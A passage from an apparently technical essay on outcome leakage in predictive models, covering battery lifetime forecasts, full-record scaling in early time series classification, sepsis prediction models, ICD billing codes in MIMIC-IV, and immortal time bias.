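| 20 cycles | 137% | 14–21% | 1.62, 0.88 | 1.28, 0.92 | 1.25, 0.93 |

If a battery wears out at cycle 12, a 20-cycle input already contains its first reading below 80%, and the position of that reading gives the answer without a forecast. Pregowska and Marynowicz interpret the falling errors as evidence that more early observation helps. That surely explains some of the improvement, but some may come from batteries that had already worn out within the input cycles.

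A legitimate 20-cycle test would include only the *at-risk set*, the batteries that have not reached end of life at the cutoff. In an appendix, the number of batteries used to test a simple straight-line fit to capacity falls from 238 at a horizon of 5 cycles to 209 at 10 and 97 at 20, presumably because the other records were too short. The at-risk set is probably smaller still, since some records continue past the end-of-life threshold. The fitted distributions suggest that it contains between 35 and 52 of the 251 batteries.

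The study does not seem to have dropped batteries in this way for its main results. The formula from the previous section gives a standard deviation of 4.5 to 4.7 cycles for the outcomes in all nine models, whatever the input length. If the 20-cycle models had been evaluated only on the long-lived minority, the spread would probably have changed. This evidence is indirect, and averaging over splits could hide such a change. If the study did keep the short-lived batteries, it is unclear what the models received in place of the missing readings.

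The 20-cycle models still miss by more than a cycle, even though most of their inputs contain the answer. A linear regression cannot express "find the first reading below 80%", and the other two methods would have to learn that rule from a couple of hundred examples. Leakage raises a model's score only as far as the model can use it. Of the nine models, the five-cycle ones are the least exposed to leakage, because nearly every battery lasts longer than the five cycles used as input. The best of them has an R² of 0.87.

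Pregowska and Marynowicz also tested how well models transfer between battery types. A random forest trained on one type (regular, recommissioned or second-life) had an RMSE of 1.20–1.40 on that type and 2.60–3.10 on the other two. A neural network's RMSE rose less, from 1.25–1.35 on its own type to 1.55–1.70 on the others. They do not specify the inputs for this test, so it is impossible to tell how much of the neural network's robustness would remain if its inputs were limited to data from before an early cutoff.

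### Knees estimated from early cycles

Pregowska and Marynowicz anticipate the objection that the knee and lifetime come from the same curve. They say they re-estimated the knee from only the first $N$ cycles and that its correlation with lifetime "remain[s] statistically significant". They conclude from this that the knee is an early indicator in its own right.

The paper gives no correlation coefficient for this test, and no value of $N$ or number of batteries. Statistical significance alone doesn't show that the correlation is strong. With 244 batteries, a correlation of 0.13 is significant at the usual 5% level but explains less than 2% of the variance. The confidence interval that follows in the text, 0.756 to 0.892, is for the knee computed from the complete curve.

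The choice of $N$ would matter a great deal. If it was 20, the input covered the whole life of most batteries, and a strong correlation would result from the original leak. If it was 5, the algorithm could not have located the knee, which came at cycle 13.4 on average. Any signal would have come instead from the shape of the early fade, which may well be useful.

The knee cycle also has a substantial effect in the study's SHAP analysis, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs. Capacities at cycles 1, 5 and 10 contribute most. Pregowska and Marynowicz state that their early models exclude descriptors like the knee cycle unless they say otherwise. The model in this analysis is therefore presumably not an early one, though a reader who saw only the ranking could easily mistake it for one.

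### Earlier forecasts on the same batteries

The original study of the ISU-ILCC batteries gives a better idea of what could be known early on. Li and colleagues aged 225 small lithium-polymer batteries, rated at 0.25 Ah, at many combinations of charging rate, discharging rate and depth of discharge (the share of the charge used in each cycle). Once a week they interrupted the ageing to measure capacity with two slow, complete cycles. They continued testing until capacity fell below 0.20 Ah, which is 80% of the rated value.

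This schedule suggests that one harmonised cycle is one weekly test. Three weeks came to just under 18% of the average lifetime, which puts the average at about 17 weeks, close to the 14.6 harmonised cycles in the 2026 study. The remaining difference may arise because Pregowska and Marynowicz measure the 80% from initial capacity, which averages 0.275 Ah, so their batteries reach end of life sooner, at about 0.22 Ah. If a harmonised cycle is a weekly test, a 20-cycle input means twenty weeks of ageing.

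Li and colleagues used only the tests from weeks zero and three. Their best feature is the change over those three weeks in the battery's *incremental capacity*, the charge it delivers per volt, between 3.6 and 3.9 volts. Its correlation with lifetime is −0.848, about as strong as the knee's 0.836 on largely the same batteries. The −0.848 is slightly inflated because the team searched many voltage ranges for the highest correlation, but it comes from measurements that an engineer would have by week three.

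They split the data by group, keeping all four batteries aged under the same conditions together. One test set had depths of discharge similar to those in training. The other had shallower cycles, below 40%, and longer lifetimes. The errors below are average percentages of the true lifetime.

| Model | Error under familiar conditions | Error under unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average training lifetime for every battery | 31.5% | 47.5% |
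| Cycling conditions only | 19.0% | 23.7% |
| Features from Severson and colleagues | 28.0% | 24.8% |
| New features, linear model with three inputs | 15.1% | 33.0% |
| New features, hierarchical model with two inputs | 16.9% | 21.8% |

The two main results, 15.1% and 21.8%, come from different models. Adding depth of discharge as a third input improved the linear model's predictions under familiar conditions but made them much worse under unfamiliar ones. The hierarchical model, which lets the link between features and lifetime vary with the cycling conditions, performed better under unfamiliar conditions.

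According to the study's abstract, the forecasts use no more than the first 15% of the data for most batteries. That figure seems too low, because three weeks of data is 15% of a 20-week life, and only 14 of the 60 groups with a listed average lasted that long. The inputs were still legitimate, because the shortest-lived battery in either test set lasted 5.2 weeks.

Under familiar conditions, the three-input model had an RMSE of 2.8 weeks, compared with 4.8 for predicting the average. That is equivalent to an R² of roughly 0.66, well below the 0.87 that Pregowska and Marynowicz report for five cycles. Two more weeks of data and the higher capacity threshold could each explain part of the difference.

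The split may explain some of it too. When single batteries are held out, the training set can include up to three others from the same group. Their lifetimes are a strong hint, as the second row of the table shows, where cycling conditions alone cut the error from 31.5% to 19.0%. Sours, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tested batteries in threes and also found that random splits gave better scores for this reason (*Early-Cycle Current Pulses Enable ML-Based Battery Cycle Life Predictions Across Manufacturers*). In the tutorial *Cycle Life Prediction for Lithium-ion Batteries*, Schaeffer, Galuppini and colleagues (2024) recommend splitting by group and name leakage as a key challenge for the field. A split by single batteries is still fair if the model will only be used under conditions that have already been tested.

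### Forecasting accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The model with full-trajectory descriptors has a mean absolute error of 0.08 cycles, or about 0.5% of the average life. Recent early-forecasting models have errors of roughly 7% to 15%.

*Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025; final version in *Energy & Environmental Science*, September 2026) reports the broadest test. It trained one neural network on 13 collections of lithium-ion batteries, using at most the first 100 cycles of voltage and current as input. The average error on held-out batteries was 15.1%, and tuning the network to individual collections reduced it to 13.7%. Lifetimes ranged from 102 to 4,999 cycles, so no battery reached end of life within the input, although the shortest-lived one had only two cycles left at cycle 100.

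*BatteryLife* (Tan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared 18 methods for this task. The better of the two leading designs there had an error of about 19.5% on the same held-out batteries, judging from the margin reported in *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)*. The new network was also more accurate with one cycle of data than the older design was with 100. Without tuning, however, it made large errors on sodium-ion, zinc-ion and large industrial batteries.

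*A Multi-Task Targeted Learning Framework for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health* reports average errors in remaining life of 3.5 cycles for the NASA batteries and 35.8 cycles for the CALCE batteries. These averages combine forecasts made at several points in each battery's life. The NASA average excludes one battery because its record stops before end of life.

The lowest percentage error comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*. They trained only on public data from small cylindrical batteries and predicted the cycle life of 123 large pouch batteries with an average error of 7.2% and an RMSE of 91 cycles. The inputs were data from the first 50 cycles for 51% of the batteries. For the rest, a second model used only the planned cycling conditions. The study appeared in *Nature*, and the battery maker Farasis Energy USA funded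 it and supplied the test batteries (University of Michigan Engineering, *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data*, 2026).

That 7.2% is not directly comparable with the 13.7%, because in the Farasis test end of life means a fall to 90% of initial capacity instead of 80%. The choice of threshold can greatly affect the error. Using inputs from the first 102 cycles, Sours and colleagues had an average error of 105 cycles for a 90% threshold, 160 for 85% and 230 for 80%.

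## Smoothing, scaling and record length as hidden routes

The values in a column headed "capacity at cycle 100" may depend on readings from hundreds of cycles later if someone smoothed, scaled or resampled the complete record before filling in the column. Few people would ask when those values became known, though they might ask it about a column headed "knee point".

The two-slope batteries all have a capacity of 0.99 at cycle 100, whether they will last 560, 920 or 1,280 cycles, so this reading cannot help predict lifetime. The table shows how the early data change when a modeller processes the whole record first, and the R² of a linear regression of lifetime on the processed values.

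| What the modeller records | Lasts 560 cycles | Lasts 920 cycles | Lasts 1,280 cycles | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at cycle 100, as measured | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Height at cycle 100 of a straight line fitted to the whole life | 1.002 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.99 |
| Capacity at cycle 100, scaled by the whole life's mean and spread | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.999 |
| Capacity at cycle 100, divided by the final capacity at cycle 1,300 | 16.5 | 2.36 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
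| Cycle 100 as a fraction of total life | 0.179 | 0.109 | 0.078 | 0.95 |
| Capacity one tenth of the way through life | 0.9944 | 0.9908 | 0.9872 | 1 |

Every feature except the raw reading has a different value for each kind of battery, so a decision tree could predict the lifetime exactly from any one of them. None of these features can be used at cycle 100, because the readings up to that point do not determine their values.

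### Smoothing and curve fitting

Capacity readings are noisy, and a common remedy is to replace each one with the average of its neighbours on both sides. Suppose the modeller averages over 101 cycles and wants the smoothed capacity at cycle 390:

$$\tilde{Q}(390)=\frac{1}{101}\sum_{n=340}^{440}Q(n).$$

For the batteries with knees at 800 and 1,200, this average is 0.9610, the same as the raw reading. For the battery with its knee at 400, the last 40 readings in the window come after the knee and pull the average down to 0.9537. If single readings scatter by 0.005, the average scatters by only about 0.0005, so the gap of 0.0073 is easy to detect. A model with this feature can therefore identify the short-lived battery ten cycles before its knee. The model's R² is 0.75, which an engineer using only the readings available at the time could not reach until after the knee.

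An average over the 101 cycles ending with cycle 390 avoids the problem. Its value is the same for all three batteries, but it lags capacity by 50 cycles when capacity changes at a constant rate.

Centred smoothing uses readings from only half a window ahead, whereas a curve fitted to the whole record can bring back information from any later cycle. In the table, the steep fall at the end of life tilts the straight line, which lifts its early part above the data. This lift is largest for the battery that lasts 560 cycles, so that battery appears to be the healthiest at cycle 100. A value of 1.002 would not look odd, since the real batteries in Severson and colleagues' study had gained 0.2% by then. A more flexible curve would stay closer to the early readings and leak less. The curves that Pregowska and Marynowicz fit carry the same risk.

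### Scaling by the record's own statistics

To *z-normalise* a record is to subtract its mean $\mu$ and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z(n)=\frac{Q(n)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The three batteries' readings have means of 0.951, 0.947 and 0.934 and standard deviations of 0.052, 0.042 and 0.042 over their whole lives. Standardizing with these figures therefore turns the same reading of 0.99 into 0.74, 1.03 or 1.35, values that happen to be almost linear in lifetime.

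Scaling by the minimum or final value can leak lifetimes in one collection of batteries and be harmless in another, depending on when the laboratory stopped testing. If every test ends at a capacity of 0.8, both values are 0.8 for every battery, so dividing by them leaks nothing. If every test ends at cycle 1,300, the final capacities are 0.06, 0.42 and 0.78, and dividing by them reveals the lifetimes.

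Scaling is acceptable when it uses only data available at the cutoff. A modeller can divide by the battery's initial capacity, or use a mean and standard deviation computed only up to the cutoff. Constants from the complete records of the training batteries are also fine, because an engineer would have them before the new battery starts.

### Fractions of life, resampling and padding

Batteries last for different numbers of cycles. Rescaling time to run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end of life puts them on a common axis, but it also leaks their lifetimes. If a battery lasts $T$ cycles, cycle 100 becomes $100/T$, and a model can recover $T$ with one division.

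Resampling to a fixed number of points does the same thing less visibly. If the modeller reduces each record to 100 evenly spaced points, the tenth point falls roughly at cycle 56, 92 or 128. All three batteries are still on the slow slope, so capacity there is

$$Q(0.1\,T)=1-0.00001\,T,$$

an exact linear function of lifetime. An engineer at cycle 128 has all of the readings involved but doesn't know which one to use.

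Researchers who classify partial recordings often measure time in this way. *Alert* (2025), a method that learns when to stop waiting for more data and assign a class, divides each recording into 20 steps of 5% of its length, partly to standardise recordings of different lengths. This is harmless if all recordings have the same length, but otherwise nobody can tell when the first 5% is over until the recording has ended.

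Wu, Song and colleagues point out in *Variable-length time series classification* that standard neural networks have trouble with inputs of varying length. Modellers therefore often pad short records with zeros. If the zeros go in front so that all the records end together, a 560-cycle record padded to 1,280 begins with 720 zeros, and a model can work out the battery's lifetime from their number before it reaches a real reading. Zeros at the end do no harm if the modeller cuts the record at the cutoff before computing anything. But an average over the whole padded row depends on lifetime, and is 0.42 for the shortest-lived battery and 0.93 for the longest-lived.

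### Filling gaps from later values

Suppose a fault wipes out all readings between cycles 380 and 420. Drawing a straight line across the gap gives a capacity at cycle 390 of 0.9565 for the battery with its knee at 400 and 0.9610 for the other two. The difference comes from the reading at cycle 420. Carrying the last reading forward gives 0.962 for all three, which is slightly out of date but was available at cycle 390.

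Gaps can also come from the measurement schedule. Li and colleagues measured capacity once a week, so daily values for their batteries would have to be filled in for six days out of seven. Interpolation would calculate each missing value partly from the next weekly test, up to six days later. For batteries that last about 17 weeks, six days is about 5% of a lifetime.

### The dispute over early classification

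Computer scientists openly disagree about scaling by the whole record. *Early classification of time series* means assigning a recording to a class, such as a normal or an abnormal heartbeat, after seeing only its beginning. Researchers usually test their methods on the UCR (University of California, Riverside) archive, which has 128 collections of labelled recordings. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), citing the archive's curators, report in *Early Classification of Time Series* that 71% of the reference collections hold recordings z-normalised over their full length. Similarly, of the 85 collections used in *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026), 70 came already scaled.

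Z-normalising over the complete recording is legitimate for ordinary classification, because the classifier sees the complete recording anyway, but it still has to be done correctly. Correct z-normalisation makes the sum of squared values the same for all recordings of equal length. In the heartbeat dataset ECG200 the sums differ, and according to *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026), the sum alone classifies the data perfectly.

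Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) argued in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* that almost all work on early classification had used information from the future. A method that sees the first third of a scaled recording uses values that depend on the other two thirds. The paper's main example was GunPoint, a popular test dataset that Keogh created in 2003. In it, two actors either draw a gun or point a finger, and a video tracker reduces the movement of the right hand to 150 numbers.

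Wu and colleagues added a random constant between −1 and 1 to each test recording, which moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They compared this to tilting the camera by about 1.9 degrees. Six published algorithms, in two variants of three approaches, did much worse:

| Approach | Accuracy on scaled recordings | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (ECTS, RelaxedECTS) | 86.7%, 86.7% | 68.7%, 68.7% |
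| Short distinctive patterns (EDSC-CHE, EDSC-KDE) | 94.7%, 95.3% | 62.7%, 58.7% |
| Reliability of the class given the data so far (Rel. Class., LDG Rel. Class.) | 90.0%, 91.3% | 70.0%, 71.3% |

With two classes, guessing would be right about half the time. An ordinary classifier that runs after the recording ends and rescales all of it would not be affected by the shift.

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues replied within months in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (2021). They accepted that scaling a recording leaks information about its later part and that this biases some published results. But they argued that this does not discredit the field, because many methods do not compare recordings by distance and so do not need scaled data. They recommended that researchers drop "the few z-normalized datasets" from the shared benchmark.

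The two sides agreed on the narrow point about scaling. "Few" was an odd word for what may be 71% of the collections, a figure that three of the same researchers later cited. The argument about methods is also incomplete, because if the data are already scaled, even a method that doesn't need scaling receives values that depend on future observations.

The rest of the dispute was about whether early classification is worth attempting. Wu and colleagues compared it to recognising the word "cat" before the speaker has finished saying "catalog". Achenchabe and colleagues answered that a good method learns from ambiguous examples and waits when delay does little harm. That works only if the training data contain such examples. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026), an audit of all 128 UCR collections, supports Wu and colleagues here because every recording is a ready-cut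 extract, so results on the archive don't show whether a method can find a pattern in a continuous stream. When Wu and colleagues hid GunPoint recordings in long stretches of random data, a leading method called TEASER raised thousands of false alarms for every correct one.

Pre-cut recordings can also make a method's decisions seem earlier than they are. The GunPoint actors waited about a second after a cue, acted for about two seconds and then rested until the five-second recording ended. The action is therefore over by about the 90th of the 150 values, so a method that decides at 60% of the recording has received data from the whole action.

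### Two experiments that measured different things

Renault and colleagues, a team that includes three of those who wrote the 2021 reply, later tested the effect of scaling directly. They gathered 35 collections of unscaled recordings, made a z-normalised copy of each, and trained and tested nine methods on both versions. The score was a cost that combines errors and delay,

$$\text{cost}=\alpha\cdot(\text{share of wrong answers})+(1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{average share of the recording used}),$$

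with weights $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. Only at $\alpha=0.8$ were any differences statistically significant, and there scaling made things worse: eight of the nine methods had a higher average cost on the scaled copies, two of them significantly. For one of the leading methods, Calimera, the average difference was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One experiment found a collapse and the other found almost no effect, mainly because Wu and colleagues changed only the test recordings, whereas Renault and colleagues retrained each method on the kind of data it would be tested on.

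A shift at test time can lower the accuracy of a model that has never used future data. For example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 is always right if its only input is an unscaled reading that is 0 for one class and 1 for the other. Adding a random constant between −1 and 1 to each test reading moves a quarter of the readings across the threshold, so accuracy falls to 75%. The shift applied to the scaled recordings was also larger than the comparison with a tilted camera suggests, because it was typically 0.58 standard deviations.

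Leakage from later readings probably explains little of the drop on GunPoint. Wu and colleagues also classified GunPoint from the beginning of each series, at every length from 20 readings up, scaling each beginning by only its own mean and spread. Their error curve was better than most in the literature. The actors fumble with the holster early, so a method can detect the fumbling without using later readings.

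The shift test shows that the six algorithms could not have run on live recordings as published. They expect scaled values, which require the mean of the full recording, and a wrong guess at that mean lowers accuracy about as much as in the test. This problem is separate from an inflated score. Renault and colleagues' experiment could not detect it because their test recordings were scaled with the correct mean, which depends on future data.

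Their experiment was better suited to finding an inflated score, but it measured the net result of two opposing effects. The leak helps a method, and losing the recording's original level and spread hurts it. Renault and colleagues describe both effects, yet they take the "inconclusive" result to mean that the variance of these recordings carries no useful information. It could equally mean that the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.

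The recordings (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 9) begin alike, but scaling each over its full length turns their first two values into (−1, 1) and (−0.66, −0.40). The smaller early movement in the second recording reveals the later spike, which is the mechanism that Renault and colleagues describe. Scaling the first two values again, using only their own mean and spread, turns both pairs into (−1, 1) and removes the leak. This works even on data that arrived already scaled, although the original values can't be recovered, as critics of scaled data say. Comparing full-length scaling with this second scaling would isolate the leak, because both discard the original level and spread.

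With the second scaling, each new measurement changes the scaled values of all earlier ones, which can confuse a classifier that has to work at every length. TEASER has scaling built in, but accounts differ on how the scaling is done. Renault and colleagues describe TEASER as rescaling at every step, and Wu and colleagues, who warned its creators before publication, exempt it from their criticism. Akasiadis, Kladis and colleagues (2022), in *Early Time-Series Classification Algorithms*, describe it as scaling the training recordings before cutting them, which they call a potentially major issue.

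In practice, researchers have largely followed the one recommendation both sides could accept. Akasiadis and colleagues restricted their comparison to 12 collections that are unscaled, unfold in time and leave enough time to act on a forecast. *Alert* uses 30 unscaled collections to avoid possible leakage, citing Wu and colleagues. The problem the shift test really exposed has received attention more recently. In *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026) note that most methods still assume conditions in use will match those in training, and test what happens when conditions drift. They find that a system that updates its classifier and stopping rule together copes better than one that trains them separately.

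Part of this dispute does not apply to battery forecasting. Wu and colleagues argue that data can rarely be left unscaled, because the level of a signal such as a heartbeat trace drifts for reasons with no medical meaning. They make an exception for problems where the value itself matters, such as a boiler whose pressure is nearing its limit. Battery capacity is such a value, because end of life is defined by a capacity threshold. A battery modeller can therefore leave the readings unscaled, or divide them by initial capacity, and lose little.

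### Windows that depend on the outcome

A modeller can leak the outcome without changing any reading, through the choice of where each record ends. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a common case from hospitals. To predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the modeller uses records that run from admission to onset for patients who developed it. The other patients have no onset, so their records run to discharge.

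Suppose three patients develop sepsis on days 2, 4 and 5, three others go home on days 3, 6 and 9, and each record ends at that event. A model that assigns higher risk to shorter records ranks the sepsis patient first in seven of the nine pairs, for an AUC of 0.78, without using any medical information. On day 2 in the ward, patients admitted at the same time all have two-day records, so the AUC falls to 0.5.

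Deleting the length-of-stay column does not stop the leakage, because the number of blood tests, the total volume of fluids and the highest temperature so far all tend to grow with the length of the record. Events that typically happen shortly before discharge also leak, and Lasko and colleagues give the example of weaning a patient from a ventilator. Weaning may be a good sign, but these records exaggerate how good, because the record of a patient who developed sepsis, recovered and then came off the ventilator stops before the weaning.

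Windows of equal length can also leak the outcome. If the modeller uses the last 24 hours before sepsis onset for one group and the last 24 hours before discharge for the other, the model learns to distinguish sick patients from patients who are ready to go home. Most patients it would assess in use are neither. The window must end at a point that staff could identify without knowing the outcome, such as 48 hours after admission for everyone still in hospital and free of sepsis.

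Record length can also leak the label when a model predicts whether a battery will fail within a fixed period. If a laboratory runs a test for 1,000 cycles but removes each battery at end of life, the row count gives the label without error, because every survivor has exactly 1,000 rows and each failed battery has fewer, such as 560 or 920.

Lasko and colleagues discuss this leak as one reason clinical models do badly at new hospitals. But testing a model on a second hospital's old records may not reveal the leak. If the researchers there also cut the records at onset and at discharge, the model will score well again, and the failure will appear only when doctors use the model on patients still in the hospital.

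## Records written or revised after the outcome

Some values in a record carry a date much earlier than when they were recorded. For example, hospital diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which are used largely for billing, become final only after discharge. A research database may still attach them to the admission, beside the patient's age and sex, where they look like facts known on the first day.

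*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies days later after a cardiac arrest. On arrival, the only code available is for abdominal pain, but a model trained on the finished record also gets the codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest.

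### Predicting death from billing codes

The same study, published in December 2025, trained three standard models to predict death in hospital from ICD codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or medicines. The data covered 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death, from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. AUC on the test admissions was between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than for published models that had used much more of the same hospital's records. The test admissions were the most recent ones, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. As with the knee point, this split did not prevent leakage, because the test records, like the training records, were already finished.

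In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and a palliative care consultation by 98. The estimate for brain death is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 13 to 948. Brain death is legally a form of death in the United States, so that code restates the outcome. The other two models relied heavily on codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders, which often follow from a doctor's judgement that the patient is dying. One of them also used a code for superficial injury to the cornea. The study suggests that staff record such a minor injury when the patient has nothing more serious, so the code may signal a low risk of death.

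Only part of the 0.976 is leakage, because doctors know about a broken leg within the hour and a diabetes code may have been in the patient's file for years. Measuring the leaked part would require training a second model on only the codes known at arrival. This isn't possible with MIMIC-IV, which keeps the final codes but not when staff added or changed them. The nearest substitute is the codes from a patient's earlier admissions.

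The study also checked how often other researchers had made this mistake. It examined 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, starting with those most cited per year. Of these, 92 predicted an event during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that stay's ICD codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against. The study did not rerun the 37 models, so how much each one gained from the codes is unknown. A model with hundreds of other inputs might lose little accuracy without the codes.

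Filtering by date is difficult because many timestamps do not show when a value became available. The "present on admission" flag that American hospitals attach to some diagnoses does not solve this problem, because coders assign the flag after they have assigned the codes. Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, give a smaller example. A nurse may start a dose at 10:17 and chart it against the 10:00 order. A forecast at 10:05 that counts this dose as given is using information from twelve minutes later. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* recommends using the time when the hospital's system stored each value, which is close to the time the value became available.

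Correct timestamps can reveal leakage only if the moment of prediction is defined. One of the ten studies that Ganatra and colleagues review presents a model of deaths among children with respiratory disease but specifies neither a starting time nor a prediction window, so readers cannot tell which of the model's inputs would have been available at the time of prediction.

### Orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion

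In a model that predicts sepsis, an antibiotic order can be a leak even though it has a reliable timestamp and is available as soon as the doctor enters it. Like the anti-hypertensive drugs in the hypertension model, it can reveal what the doctor already suspects, in this case an infection. Laboratory tests can reveal the same suspicion before any result comes back. Ganatra and colleagues point out that tests appear in the record only when a clinical question prompts them.

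Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in a widely used commercial model from the hospital record software supplier Epic Systems. The model produces a risk score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. They used its scores from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each patient they took the highest score within a given period, then shortened the period in two steps. In the last row below, the period ends at the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all of which suggest that staff suspected sepsis.

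| Scores included | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Kamran and colleagues present the first row as an upper bound, since it includes scores from after the onset of sepsis. The second row shows the result of the usual test for such models. But in 85% of sepsis cases, an order suggesting sepsis came before the patient met the criteria, so many of those scores came too late to alert anyone. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, the same share a hospital would get by picking patients at random.

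The Epic model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 for several reasons. One is that less information is available early in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To allow for this, the team built a simpler model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If earlier prediction lowered the Epic model's AUC by about the same 0.09, the remaining 0.06 of its 0.15 drop is a rough estimate of how much it had gained from doctors' orders.

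An AUC of 0.47 is also below chance, probably because the analysis used each patient's highest score. Suppose the scores are pure noise, a septic patient has one score before treatment, and a patient without sepsis has three before discharge. Each of the four scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the septic patient ranks first only a quarter of the time, and the AUC is 0.25. In the Michigan data, half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and the analysis seems to have included all their scores. Real scores change slowly, so the effect would be much weaker than in the example, but it could easily push a useless model's AUC a little below 0.5.

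The same mechanism, a form of the record-length leak, raises the AUC of 0.87 in the first row. Septic patients stayed a median of 268 hours, about three times as long as the others, so they had more chances to get a high score.

### The second version of the sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of the model that hospitals train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. Its AUC before onset was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site. When they included only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among detected sepsis cases, the median warning before such an order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. But at a threshold that detected 60% of cases, 74% to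 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

These results are much better than Michigan's for the first version, but part of the stability may come from the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 standard, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An untreated patient therefore cannot count as a case, however ill, and the date of onset depends partly on the orders that the test is supposed to exclude.

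The problem is clearer in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, where Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. But they had dated onset from the qualifying culture or antibiotics, so this cutoff would have removed few scores, if any.

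SEP-1, the sepsis definition used in American hospital quality reporting, gives a fairer test because it dates onset from signs of inflammation and organ failure, whether or not a doctor has ordered anything. Under SEP-1, the AUC was 0.94 and fell only slightly when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after cultures or antibiotics were ordered. This is better evidence that the new version doesn't depend on those orders.

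The results for lactate orders are harder to interpret. Under Sepsis-3, stopping at the first lactate order lowered AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, which does not fit well with the paper's report of no significant degradation under any definition. Yet the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise when cases are more common among the patients tested, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Perhaps the analysis kept only patients who had a lactate order, a sicker group in which sepsis is harder to pick out. If so, some of the fall in AUC was not caused by leakage.

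A model in use can also influence the outcome it is scored on. In the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, doctors saw the alerts. An alert may prompt doctors to order a culture and antibiotics, which count toward labeling the patient as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version came into use. Dutta and colleagues avoided this risk by hiding the scores from staff.

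Taking the highest score per patient still inflates the apparent accuracy of the second version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 by that method in 31,951 hospital stays, but only 0.62 when they evaluated every score separately. In Wong and colleagues' closest equivalent, which checked whether sepsis followed each score at any time in the stay, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.83. A doctor looking at a score does not know whether it will be the highest of the stay, so the lower figures are closer to what the doctor experiences.

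### Immortal time

Medical researchers often compare patients who responded to a treatment with patients who did not. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival*, a study of a rare skin cancer, explains that this comparison can mislead because responders must have survived until their response, while the others could have died at any time. Epidemiologists call the time before the response *immortal time*, because by definition nobody in the responding group can die during it.

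Suppose 200 patients start a treatment, and 40 die within three months. At three months, half of the 160 survivors show a response that has no effect on how long they live. Over the next nine months, a quarter of the responders and a quarter of the non-responders die.

| | Responders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 80 | 120 |
| Deaths before three months | 0 | 40 |
| Deaths from three months to one year | 20 | 20 |
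| Alive at one year | 60 (75%) | 60 (50%) |

Responding to treatment seems to raise one-year survival from 50% to 75%, although it has no effect on survival. Among patients still alive at three months, one-year survival is 75% for both responders and non-responders. A model meant to predict survival at the start of treatment would learn this false pattern if "responded" were a feature in its training data, and the value of that feature would not yet be known for a new patient.

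Real studies show differences of this size. Kuwabara, Ohya and colleagues (2026), in *Association of Immune‐Related Adverse Events and the Efficacy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, followed 129 people with advanced lung cancer who took drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. These drugs can also make the immune system attack healthy organs, and some doctors have seen this side effect as a good sign. The 58 patients who ever had it survived a median of 44.3 months, compared with 17.9 months for the rest. The *hazard ratio*, which compares the two groups' death rates at any given time, was 0.42, so the side effect appeared to cut the death rate by more than half.

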